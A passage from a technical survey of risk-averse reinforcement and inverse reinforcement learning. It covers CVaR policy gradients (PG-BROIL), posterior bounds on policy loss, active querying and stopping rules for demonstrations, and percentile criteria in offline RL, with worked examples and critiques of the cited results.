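∇ρ_i(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · A_i(s_t, a_t) ].

Here A_i is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is under R_i than the policy's average choice in that state. Following this gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. The transition probabilities do not appear in the formula because they do not depend on θ. The agent must be able to act in the environment or a simulator of it, but it does not need a model of how the environment works.

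The gradient of the mean return is the average of these gradients, Σ_i p_i ∇ρ_i. For the CVaR, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev contains a maximum over the threshold σ. Since the best threshold σ* already maximises the expression, one can hold it fixed while differentiating with respect to θ. A hypothesis whose return lies above σ* has no shortfall and drops out, and one below σ* contributes p_i ∇ρ_i / (1 − α). Weighting the two parts by λ and 1 − λ gives

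∇ objective = Σ_i p_i c_i ∇ρ_i(θ),

where c_i = λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if ρ_i ≤ σ*, and c_i = λ otherwise.

Advantages are linear in the rewards, so this is an ordinary policy gradient step on the blended reward function Σ_i p_i c_i R_i. Each update can change which hypotheses lie in the tail, and therefore the blend. At λ = 1 the blend is always the posterior mean. Using baseline regret instead of return can change only which hypotheses lie in the tail, because the demonstrator's return doesn't depend on θ.

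CVaR is concave in the occupancies but not in a network's parameters, so gradient ascent may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, analyse a similar method with the same 1/(1 − α) weights. They prove that it approaches a stationary point, with an error of order T^(−1/2) + r^(−1/2) after T updates that each use r samples. Their posterior is over transition probabilities, so each update takes more computation, because each set of dynamics produces different trajectories. When only the reward is uncertain, the same trajectories can be used for every reward hypothesis.

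### One update and what it costs

PG-BROIL repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Add up the rewards along each trajectory under every hypothesis, and average over the batch to estimate each ρ_i.
3. Try each ρ_i in turn as σ in the CVaR formula, and keep the one that gives the highest value as σ*.
4. Compute c_i for each hypothesis, and give each recorded action the weight Σ_i p_i c_i A_i(s_t, a_t).
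5. Update θ with these weights in place of the usual advantages.

The method needs no more trial runs than an ordinary policy gradient, and Javed and colleagues point out that trial runs are often the bottleneck. It does require more computation. With their usual batch of 4,000 steps, 20 hypotheses require 80,000 reward evaluations. If the rewards are weighted sums of features, one can sum the features once and reuse the totals for every hypothesis. Each hypothesis also needs its own advantage estimates, but with linear rewards these can all be computed from one set of predictions about future features.

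For most tasks the method uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far one update can move the action probabilities. The simplest imitation task needed 50 batches, or 200,000 steps, while the robot arm and the Atari game needed 800 batches each, or 3.2 million steps. The policy is not yet cautious during those steps, so a physical robot trained this way could drive through the mud many times before learning to avoid it. In practice, the method therefore needs a simulator.

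### How much the tail counts

Suppose there are 20 equally likely hypotheses and α is 0.95, so the tail holds exactly one of them. At λ = 0.8, the worst hypothesis has c = 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8 and the other 19 have c = 0.8. Multiplying c by p_i = 1/20 gives each hypothesis's share in the blended reward function.

| λ | c, worst hypothesis | c, each other hypothesis | Share of the worst hypothesis |
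|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 0.2 | 16.2 | 0.2 | 81% |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

At λ = 0 the agent trains on a single reward function at a time, the one under which its current policy does worst.

The condition ρ_i ≤ σ* can put too many hypotheses in the tail, because σ* is itself the return of one of the hypotheses. In this example, every σ from the lowest return to the second lowest gives the same CVaR, so rounding error or the order of the list determines which end of that range the search in step 3 keeps. If it keeps the second lowest, two hypotheses count as the tail, and at λ = 0 their shares add up to 200%. They should add up to 100%, because raising the return by one unit under every hypothesis raises the CVaR by one unit.

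The same thing happens when the threshold hypothesis has more probability than the tail can hold. Javed and colleagues ran PG-BROIL on CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart on a track balances a pole. The reward was b times the cart's position, with seven equally likely values of b from −1 to 0.2. The average of b is −0.4, so the left side of the track, where positions are negative, is better on average, but it is worse than the centre if b is 0.2. With α = 0.95, the tail holds 5% of the probability, but the worst hypothesis has 14%, so the printed rule gives it 2.9 times the weight it should have in the CVaR term. Moving left improves the true soft-robust objective if λ is above 1/3, but under the printed rule it does so only if λ is above 0.59. If the code follows the printed rule, the resulting policies are more cautious than they should be for their λ. The remedy is to count the threshold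 hypothesis only up to the probability still free in the tail, as in Acerbi and Tasche's definition of CVaR.

### Why training can be unstable at low λ

CartPole also shows why a small λ makes optimisation harder. At λ = 0 the cart should stay in the centre, where the return is 0 under every hypothesis. Slightly to the left of the centre, the worst hypothesis is b = 0.2, and the gradient pushes the cart to the right. Slightly to the right, the worst hypothesis is b = −1, and the gradient pushes the cart to the left five times as hard. Neither push weakens as the cart approaches the centre, so with a fixed step size the policy keeps overshooting. Noise in the estimated returns makes this worse, because when several hypotheses are nearly tied, the one that appears worst can change from batch to batch. A larger λ shrinks the jump in the gradient at the centre and adds a contribution from the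 mean reward, which doesn't depend on which hypothesis is worst.

Javed and colleagues suspected this kind of switching when their navigation policy did worse at λ = 0 than at λ = 0.2, but it doesn't fit that task well. The five hypotheses there differ only in the bonus for crossing grass, so the −500 hypothesis is the worst whenever the robot touches the grass. In the blended reward function, the bonus is −500 at λ = 0 and −399 at λ = 0.2. Agents trained on such similar rewards should behave much alike, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain the gap. The smooth entropic risk measure didn't help, which also counts against the sharp edge as the main cause.

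Ties could be part of the problem. If a whole batch stays off the grass, all five hypotheses have the same return and the printed rule puts every one of them in the tail. With α = 0.96, the setting for this task, and λ = 0, the total weight on the hypotheses is then 20 times what it is for a batch that touches the grass. Adam, the optimiser they used, cancels a constant factor but not one that changes abruptly between batches. This can't be the full explanation either, since the factor is still 17 at λ = 0.2.

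A possible remedy is to have the agent learn the task before it learns to avoid risk. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) does this for uncertainty about the environment. On a simulated running robot, for example, training used the ordinary objective for 2.5 million steps and then the CVaR for the last 0.5 million. The equivalent in PG-BROIL would be to start at λ = 1 and lower λ during training.

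### Collecting trash from three comparisons

When the experiments used a prior over rewards instead of demonstrations, lowering λ made the policies more cautious, as intended. The navigating robot cut straight across the grass at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45 and almost entirely avoided it at low values. A simulated arm entered a region of uncertain value in fewer episodes as λ fell. The harder tests started from demonstrations, and for these Javed and colleagues sampled reward hypotheses with Bayesian REX, which infers reward weights from comparisons between trajectories.

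In the first test, TrashBot, a robot had to pick up litter from a white area and keep out of the grey border around it. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to produce the trajectories, and the learner received three pairs of them, each with one trajectory marked as preferred. The reward was a weighted sum of three yes-or-no features: being on grey, being on white and picking up trash. In the second test, the arm had to reach a target. The learner received five comparisons from a setting where the doubtful region was never near the target and no demonstration entered the region. The researchers then moved the target so that the region sometimes lay in the way. The reward had two features, one for the target and one for the region.

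The table gives averages per episode with standard deviations. TrashBot episodes last 100 steps and the arm's last 200.

| Method | Trash collected | Steps on grey | Arm: steps in doubtful region | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
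| Most likely reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
| Posterior mean reward | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions directly. In TrashBot, it learned only from the better trajectory of each pair, as did GAIL and RAIL. The most informative comparison is with the posterior mean reward, because PG-BROIL optimises this at λ = 1.

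PG-BROIL's lead in TrashBot is far too large to be noise over ten training seeds, and GAIL collected only 3.3 pieces even with 82 times as many training steps. The figure for grey steps is less reliable. In a second evaluation with the same amount of training, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but took 2.0 steps on grey, compared with 1.2 for the policy optimized for the mean reward.

It's less clear that caution about the reward produced the lead. The mean reward function penalised grey and gave white floor and trash roughly equal weights. The robot is on white floor at almost every step and picks up trash only occasionally, so nearly all of its return comes from staying on white. Javed and colleagues conclude that it had little incentive to collect trash, but the best policy for this reward function would collect as much as it could without straying onto grey. An episode always lasts 100 steps,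 and a robot that stays on white earns the same white reward whether or not it collects trash. The trained policy averaged 1.6 pieces, so training failed to find the best policy, probably because the large, nearly constant reward for white obscured the reward for trash.

Many of the sampled hypotheses gave white a negative weight. A robot that spends its time on white gets its lowest returns under these hypotheses, so they tend to make up the tail. Blending them in lowers the weight on white, which makes trash stand out more. The tail term may have helped mainly by making the reward function easier to optimise. One could test this by subtracting a constant from the mean reward at every step, which doesn't change the best policy, and retraining on the result.

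### An arm in an unfamiliar layout and a boxing game

The arm is closer to the delivery robot's situation, since the demonstrations gave no evidence about the region. Every hypothesis had a strongly positive weight on the target, while the weight on the region ranged from −1 to +1. With α = 0.90 and λ = 0.15, PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode in the region, compared with 13.5 for the policy trained on the mean reward. It spent slightly more time at the target, but with standard deviations above 60 and only three training seeds, that difference could easily be due to chance. GAIL and RAIL also kept out of the region but hardly ever reached the target.

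The policy trained on the mean reward did badly partly through bad luck. If the prior treats good and bad regions alike and the demonstrations provide no information about them, the region's true posterior mean weight is zero. The average came out positive because the researchers thinned the posterior to 20 samples. If the weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average of 20 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.13, so its sign is random. If it had been negative, the risk-neutral policy would also have avoided the region. PG-BROIL doesn't depend on that sign, because 20 draws almost always include some strongly negative weights.

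In the last test, PG-BROIL learned the Atari game Boxing from three comparisons between runs of a barely trained player. The features recorded whether the player had landed a hit, taken a hit or kept its distance. The mean reward put a high weight on landing hits, so a policy trained on it stayed close to the opponent and exposed to its punches. PG-BROIL, with α = 0.90 and λ = 0.3, landed 23.9 more hits than it took, with a standard deviation of 13.5 over three seeds. The five comparison methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

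The TrashBot and Boxing results are for the best λ tried, which favours PG-BROIL. More importantly, Javed and colleagues wrote all the features by hand and left learning from raw images to future work. In each task the two or three features covered exactly the things that mattered, so none of the tests included a hazard that the features could not represent.

### Neural networks for the reward

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) did the opposite, using neural networks for the reward and a table for the policy. Their learner observes rewards in familiar situations, so it doesn't need demonstrations. They trained 2,000 networks to predict these rewards, treated the set as a posterior and optimised Chen and Bowling's k-of-N criterion, which is close to CVaR. The networks received raw images, and nobody told the agent which action was safe.

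In one task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and can either name it, for a reward of 1 if correct, or ask for help, for a certain reward of 0.25. The agents were then tested on pictures of clothing. Those that relied on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. The most cautious agent, which planned for the worst of 20 networks, asked for help on 89% of the pictures when it treated each one as a separate problem, but on 29% when it optimised one policy for all of them together. The rate fell because the worst network was then the one that predicted the lowest average reward over thousands of pictures, and a network that predicts too low a reward for one picture may predict a high one for the next.

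The caution also depended on the training data. When the networks were trained on 1% of the digits with slightly noisy rewards, planning for those that predicted lower rewards no longer led the agent to ask for help, because the networks had not learned that the reward for help is constant. In a small driving task, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but appeared on the road afterwards. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some networks also predicted the penalty for obstacles on the road.

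Their algorithm draws new hypotheses at every iteration, so unlike PG-BROIL, it doesn't adapt to one fixed list of 20. Its guarantee holds even if training oscillates. A policy picked at random from all those produced during training is likely to be close to optimal, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations. The experiments used the last policy instead. But the method assumes known transition probabilities and must evaluate each policy exactly. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the approach to environments where the agent cannot always observe its reward, including new states where it may never get an accurate estimate.

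### Recent work on CVaR and deep policies

Much of the recent work on CVaR with deep policies concerns chance outcomes under a known reward, and the objective has proved difficult to optimise. In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024), a policy trained with a plain CVaR policy gradient learned to balance a pendulum cautiously, but two simulated walking robots trained the same way never moved far from where they started. The proposed mixture policy did learn to move away from the risky area. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds the gradient of a quantile to the CVaR gradient.

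These difficulties carry over only partly to PG-BROIL. The walking robots collected 15 episodes per update and optimised the worst 20%, so each update learned from about three episodes. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) mentions the resulting problem of "blindness to success", in which good episodes never enter the tail, so the agent can't learn from them. PG-BROIL discards hypotheses instead of episodes, so the agent can still learn from a successful episode if it was successful under a hypothesis in the tail.

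No method yet combines a reward posterior learned from raw observations with a cautious deep policy trained on it. QVIRL, the variational method of Bajgar and colleagues, learned a posterior from the pixels of two Atari games. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for a strong imitation method that produces no posterior. But the paper reports CVaR policies only for gridworlds, not for Lunar Lander, a highway simulator or the Atari games.

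Combining the two methods looks feasible. QVIRL gives a joint normal distribution for the rewards of any batch of transitions, so one could draw 20 or more sets of rewards for the trajectories in a PG-BROIL batch and continue from step 2. The covariance matrix for 4,000 steps would have 16 million entries, which is manageable. Whether the resulting policy would be safer depends on the tail of QVIRL's posterior, which was already its weak point on an 8×8 grid.

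## Testing a policy and deciding whether more demonstrations are needed

Posterior samples can also test an existing policy, whether it came from BROIL, ordinary reinforcement learning or hand-written rules. One computes how well the policy would do under each sampled reward function and examines the worst results. If they are unacceptable, the agent needs more data from the demonstrator, and repeating the calculation for each starting state shows where to ask for it.

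### Bounding the policy loss

Brown and Niekum bound the policy loss, the shortfall from the best achievable return under the same hypothesis. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Under each one, subtract the policy's return from the best achievable return.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at a position k, chosen so that this loss is at least the α-quantile with probability 1 − δ.

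Here α refers to uncertainty about the reward, and δ to sampling error, which more samples would reduce. The second step requires little extra computation because the sampler has already computed the best achievable return under each hypothesis.

The position k follows from counting. Each independent sample has a loss below the α-quantile with probability α. The loss at position j is too low only if at least j samples lie below the quantile, so it is a valid bound with probability

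Σ_{i=0}^{j−1} C(N, i) α^i (1 − α)^{N−i}.

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, an average of 950 losses lie below the quantile, with a standard deviation of 6.9, so the 950th loss is a valid bound only about 46% of the time. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), Brown and Niekum's normal approximation gives 950 + 1.645 × 6.9 − 0.5 = 960.8, which they round up to the 961st loss. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) gives the exact sum above, by which the 961st loss has a confidence of 94.0% and the 962nd is the first to pass 95%. The approximation falls one position short because Brown and Niekum's version of the sum has one term too many.

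The error matters more in small samples. Even the largest of N losses lies below the α-quantile with probability α^N, so no position in the sorted losses gives 95% confidence unless α^N is at most 0.05. This requires at least 59 samples at α = 0.95 and 299 at α = 0.99. With 30 samples at α = 0.95, the approximate formula returns the 30th position, which gives only 79% confidence.

These counts assume independent samples. In their gridworlds, Brown and Niekum ran a Markov chain for 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which leaves 495 samples. If those contained only as much information as 250 independent draws, even the largest sampled loss would bound the quantile at α = 0.99 with only 92% confidence.

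CVaR has no similar bound unless the loss has a known maximum, because any sample may miss a rare, enormous loss.

### How often the bound held

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 gridworlds with eight kinds of terrain, where they knew the true reward. In one test, the policy came from an earlier IRL algorithm that matches the demonstrator's feature frequencies. The α = 0.95 bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of trials, and the α = 0.99 bound was at least as high in all of them. The α = 0.95 bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. No policy in these gridworlds can lose more than 10, because the absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1 and γ is 0.9.

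The comparison was a bound by Syed and Schapire, which came to 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine. Both figures exceed the largest possible loss, so they are uninformative. Reducing that bound to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations. But Syed and Schapire's guarantee doesn't assume a prior over rewards or a softmax demonstrator, and much of the difference between the two bounds comes from those two assumptions.

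The worst-case feature-count bound assumes that an adversary puts all the reward weight on the feature whose frequency differs most from the demonstrator's. This bound also held in every trial of the main gridworld experiment, but it was much looser than Brown and Niekum's. To check that their bound also works for poor policies, Brown and Niekum changed the optimal policy's action in up to 64 of the 81 states. After nine demonstrations, their bound still held more than 95% of the time.

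The driving test had no true reward, so it measured only whether a bound ranks policies sensibly. The learner received one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the car changed lanes at random and avoided collisions. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Posterior bound, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
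| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, aims at cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last. A car is always in some lane but rarely in a collision, so the largest difference in frequencies comes from the time the safe policy spends in the right lane. The posterior bound ranks the policies by their number of collisions, because a reward function that depends mainly on lanes cannot explain why the demonstrator kept swerving around cars.

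### What the bound guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling, at least a fraction α of the posterior probability is on hypotheses under which the loss is no larger than the bound. The bound limits the loss under the true reward only to the extent that the posterior is right.

Brown and Niekum tested this with demonstrators who took a random action 20% of the time. When the rationality parameter β in Bayesian IRL was set above 1 and up to 10, the bound was highly accurate and tighter than the feature-count bound. At β = 50, the bound was often lower than the true loss because the learner treated the random actions as deliberate.

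A biased demonstrator can make the bound useless. If the delivery robot's trainer crosses rubber three times without knowing that it ruins the wheels, the posterior probability of harm falls to almost 0 at β = 1. The shortcut then has a loss of 0 in every sample the robot is likely to draw, so the bound is 0 at any usual α, although the true loss is 7.5. Drawing more samples would only raise confidence in the wrong bound.

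### Ranking policies in Atari games

Computing a policy loss requires the best achievable return under every reward hypothesis, which takes too much computation for Atari games. Brown and colleagues therefore evaluated raw returns when they used Bayesian REX, which infers reward weights from ranked demonstrations. They ran a policy to estimate its total for each of the 64 learned features, then multiplied these totals by every sampled weight vector. This single matrix multiplication gives the whole distribution of returns.

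In Beam Rider, the mean and the 5% quantile (α = 0.95) of return under the reward posterior both correctly ranked four snapshots of an agent taken at successive stages of its training on the true score. A policy that does nothing had a true score of 0, but its mean return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best snapshot. Its mean return per step was only about a nineteenth of the best snapshot's, but its game lasted 34 times as long, running for 99,994 steps until the emulator timed out. The 5% quantile ranked it far below the best snapshot, at −1,557 compared with 31.5.

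The Breakout results show that a good policy can also have a bad tail. The table includes a policy trained on the most probable reward function.

| Policy | True score | Mean | 5% quantile | Mean, two more rankings | 5% quantile, two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Snapshot B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Snapshot C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
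| Snapshot D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the best policy had the lowest quantile, and idling had a higher one than snapshot A. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the learner had never seen anyone hit the top layers of bricks, and the posterior allowed for the possibility that hitting them was bad. Brown and colleagues added one run of the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one idle run, ranked below them. The six policies were then in the right order in both columns. A low quantile is therefore a reason to ask someone about a policy, but it is weak evidence that the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward.

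Game length could explain some of these rankings, because longer games usually had higher scores. A test on human play in Beam Rider removes that explanation. People played well, played badly, avoided shooting enemies, or pretended to play while trying to miss. All four recordings were 1,000 steps long, and both the mean and the quantile ranked them by true score. The same was true of four driving styles in Enduro, apart from a tie at zero in the true scores, so the quantile did not improve on the mean's ranking in either test.

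### Testing an optimised policy on fresh samples

The counting argument requires a policy fixed before the samples are drawn. An optimiser uses the samples to search for a policy that does well on them, so it also fits the chance features of that particular set.

The grass example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose a fully cautious robot has 20 posterior samples and α = 0.95, so that its CVaR is the lowest return in the sample. It takes the shortcut only if the sample contains neither the −500 nor the −40 hypothesis, which happens 12% of the time. Its estimated CVaR is then always 0 or higher, while the correct value is −500. If someone had chosen the shortcut before drawing the 20 samples, the estimate would have been −500 in 64% of cases.

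Brown and Niekum's method of improving a policy starts from the policy for the most likely reward function. It tries changing the action in each state, keeps the single change that most lowers the bound at α = 0.99, and repeats this until no change lowers it further. In a small gridworld, the resulting policy avoided red cells whose penalty was uncertain, as intended. But the final bound no longer has 95% confidence, because it is the lowest of many bounds computed on the same samples.

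For a short list of policies, one can divide δ by the number of policies. At α = 0.95, choosing among 20 candidates then requires at least 117 samples instead of 59. Covering every deterministic policy on an 8×8 grid with four actions would require at least 1,789 samples, and with exactly that many, the only valid bound is the largest sampled loss.

It is usually easier to draw new samples once the policy is final. In the grass example, a set of 59 fresh samples includes the −500 hypothesis at least once 95% of the time. The samples should come from a separate run of the sampler, or from a distant part of the same run. If the policy fails and someone optimises it again, the next test needs another fresh set. Fresh samples cannot show that the model of the demonstrator is wrong, because they come from the same posterior.

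### Asking where the possible loss is largest

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) uses the same bound to choose questions. Its method, ActiveVaR, computes the optimal policy for the most probable reward function. For every candidate state, it bounds the α-quantile of the policy's loss from that state, then asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest bound. It updates the posterior with the answer and repeats until the highest bound falls below a threshold. If rubber has a 10% probability of being harmful, the 0.95-quantile of the delivery robot's loss is 7.5 at the fork between the two routes and 0 further along the tile, so the robot asks at the fork.

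An older method queries the demonstrator in the states where the demonstrator's action is hardest to predict. This can waste queries on states where the choice of action makes no difference. In one of the paper's gridworlds, an agent starting near the right-hand edge had to cross a blue cell whatever it did. The older method queried there twice, while ActiveVaR used its second query to get information about yellow cells, which the agent could avoid.

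On 8×8 gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy loss faster than the older method or random questions. In a second version, the robot shows a trajectory and the person marks its good and bad parts. In that version, a method that maximises information about the reward learned more from each question than ActiveVaR did, but it took 866 seconds to choose a question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

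ActiveVaR can query the wrong state because it counts later mistakes in the loss of the state where the agent starts. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two decisions in a row. One action earns 2 and the other −2 at the first decision, and one earns 10 and the other −10 at the second. The agent doesn't know which action is better at either. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible loss is 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, this query reduces its expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas querying the second state would have reduced it to 1.

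The paper's alternative, PAC-EIG, uses only the loss from the action in each state, assuming optimal choices afterwards. It requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about whether those losses are zero, small or large. The aim is a policy whose loss is at most ε with posterior probability 1 − δ, meaning that the α-quantile of its loss is at most ε for α = 1 − δ. The paper proves an upper bound on the expected number of requests, even for a demonstrator who makes softmax errors. The bound is far too large for planning, exceeding a trillion for a grid with 100 states and four actions when β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1. In experiments on 10×10 grids with two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it met the ε and δ target within 50 requests. ActiveVaR did worse on those grids, but roughly matched the new methods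 on 8×8 grids where the agent could start anywhere.

All these methods depend on the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining it on random gridworlds. They allowed up to 30 requests for five-step trajectories and chose each request to gain information about the reward. QVIRL, their variational method, nearly matched the ValueWalk sampler. With AVRIL, the older variational method, learning stalled after about ten requests.

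In the simulated spacecraft task Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one expert trajectory and requested ten-step segments. Both ActiveVaR and the information criterion clearly outperformed random requests. However, the learner chose each request from 100 starting states taken from expert data, so it could not request segments starting from states that experts never reach, where a posterior from demonstrations is usually most uncertain.

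### Deciding when to stop

Trinh and colleagues turned the bound into a rule for when a robot has enough demonstrations. After each one, the robot updates its posterior and its policy, and it stops asking once the bound at α = 0.95 falls below a threshold. To make the threshold readable, they divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

normalised loss = (V* − V_π) / (V* − V_random).

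V*, V_π and V_random are the returns of the best policy, the robot's policy and the random policy under the same hypothesis. A threshold of 0.3 means the robot may lose up to 30% of the advantage of acting optimally over acting at random. Potential shaping and changes in reward scale cancel out.

Normalising the loss also removes the size of the stakes. For the delivery robot, taking the detour loses 1.5 if rubber is safe, and taking the shortcut loses 7.5 if rubber is harmful. If a random policy chooses each route with probability one half, the normalised loss is 2 in both cases, so the rule treats a slightly longer trip and a ruined set of wheels as equally bad. Where part of the reward is known, a threshold in the units of that part would preserve the difference.

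Trinh and colleagues also propose stopping once the policy is sufficiently better than an existing one, measured as a percentage of the existing policy's return. This percentage has the wrong sign when the existing policy's return is negative. For example, switching from the detour to the shortcut on safe rubber raises the return from −3.44 to −1.9, but their formula gives an improvement of −45%.

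They compared the normalised rule with two simpler ones in a gridworld, a driving task, Lunar Lander and a task with a lava pit. One, which stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations, was significantly less accurate than the normalised rule at recognising when the true loss was below the threshold. The other, which sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces them, was about as accurate as the normalised rule but needed more demonstrations, at least a third more in the gridworld and driving tasks. Letting the robot choose the states in which to ask for demonstrations, as in ActiveVaR, reduced the number of states it needed by a further 13%.

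Stopping too early is the most dangerous error. In a test with deliberately bad demonstrations, the rate of this error stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In a study with 11 people, 14% of the demonstrations in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. The robot stopped after seeing 22% and 25% of the states, respectively, while the simpler rules required between 45% and 69%. Participants rated its policies higher on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

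Checking after every demonstration doesn't bias the posterior, because the posterior depends on the demonstrations and not on the reason for stopping. But the risk from sampling error grows with each check, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low and the robot stops the first time a bound falls below the threshold. Drawing a larger, separate set of samples before the final decision guards against this.

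### Deferring to the demonstrator

The demonstrator can also stay available after the robot starts work. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates the demonstrator and asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator give different predictions. The agent keeps a posterior over policies the demonstrator might be following, so it needs no reward function or planning.

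At each step, the agent ranks the models by posterior probability. It keeps a model if the model's probability is at least a small fraction f of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it, and lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability.

Suppose one model of the trainer takes the tile route with probability 0.9 and the rubber route with probability 0.1, and another model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The robot takes each route with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.3 for tile and 0.1 for rubber, and asks the trainer the remaining 60% of the time. If the first model is correct, the total probability of crossing rubber is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16. In general, as long as the correct model is among those kept, the total probability of any action is at most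 1 + q times the trainer's probability of taking it, where q is the probability that the robot asks.

Cohen and colleagues prove that q tends to zero and that events that would be improbable when the demonstrator acts remain improbable when the agent acts. The environment need not be Markov or ever restart, so the result covers a robot that can permanently damage itself. The main assumption is that the demonstrator's true policy belongs to a countable list of models, each with a positive prior probability. The designer must also set f well below the prior probability of the true policy, which nobody knows exactly.

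In their simulated example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The agent has about half a million models of how the demonstrator does this, including, by construction, the true policy. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, so the agent asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

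The agent asks when the models disagree, even about a harmless choice, and doesn't ask about a dangerous choice if they agree. If the trainer crosses rubber out of ignorance, the agent learns to cross it too, and asks less often as the models converge on that behaviour.

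## Quantiles and CVaR in offline reinforcement learning

In offline RL, the recorded transitions usually include the rewards, so the posterior is over the transition probabilities. Each hypothesis is a complete model of the dynamics, and a cautious agent looks for a policy that does acceptably under the unfavourable models.

A risk measure applied only to chance outcomes does not give this protection. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compares two agents in an offline driving task, where a short route leads through hazard cells that the data may cover only a few times. Both agents use CVaR, but one applies it to the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dynamics and the other to a credal set, a set of probability distributions that represents the remaining uncertainty. The maximum-likelihood agent was unsafe while the hazard had few observations, whereas the credal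 agent was safe throughout. For example, if five recorded crossings contain no crash, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the crash probability is zero, so CVaR computed from it ignores crashes. A posterior that starts from a uniform prior still leaves a 5% chance that the crash probability exceeds 39%.

### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor studied the quantile version of this problem under the name "percentile criterion". Write ρ(π, M) for the return of policy π under a model M of the dynamics. The criterion looks for the policy π and the number y that solve

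maximise y subject to P(ρ(π, M) ≥ y) ≥ α,

where the probability is over the posterior for M. For a given policy, the largest possible y is the lower quantile of its return, so the criterion selects the policy with the highest quantile. At α = 0.5 it maximises the median return, and at α = 1 the worst case, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) points out. The number y is also useful by itself, because the policy's return under the true dynamics is at least y with posterior probability α. Return is an average over many runs, so a single run can still fall below y by chance.

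### Why uncertain dynamics are harder than uncertain rewards

For a fixed policy, return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for every day it works and survives each day with an unknown probability p. With γ = 0.9, its return is

1 + γp + γ²p² + … = 1/(1 − γp).

If p is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the return is 3.57 or 10, with a mean of 6.79. A planner that uses the average probability of 0.9 calculates a return of 5.26.

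Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximising a mix of mean and CVaR over a list of models is NP-hard, even when the mix contains only the mean.

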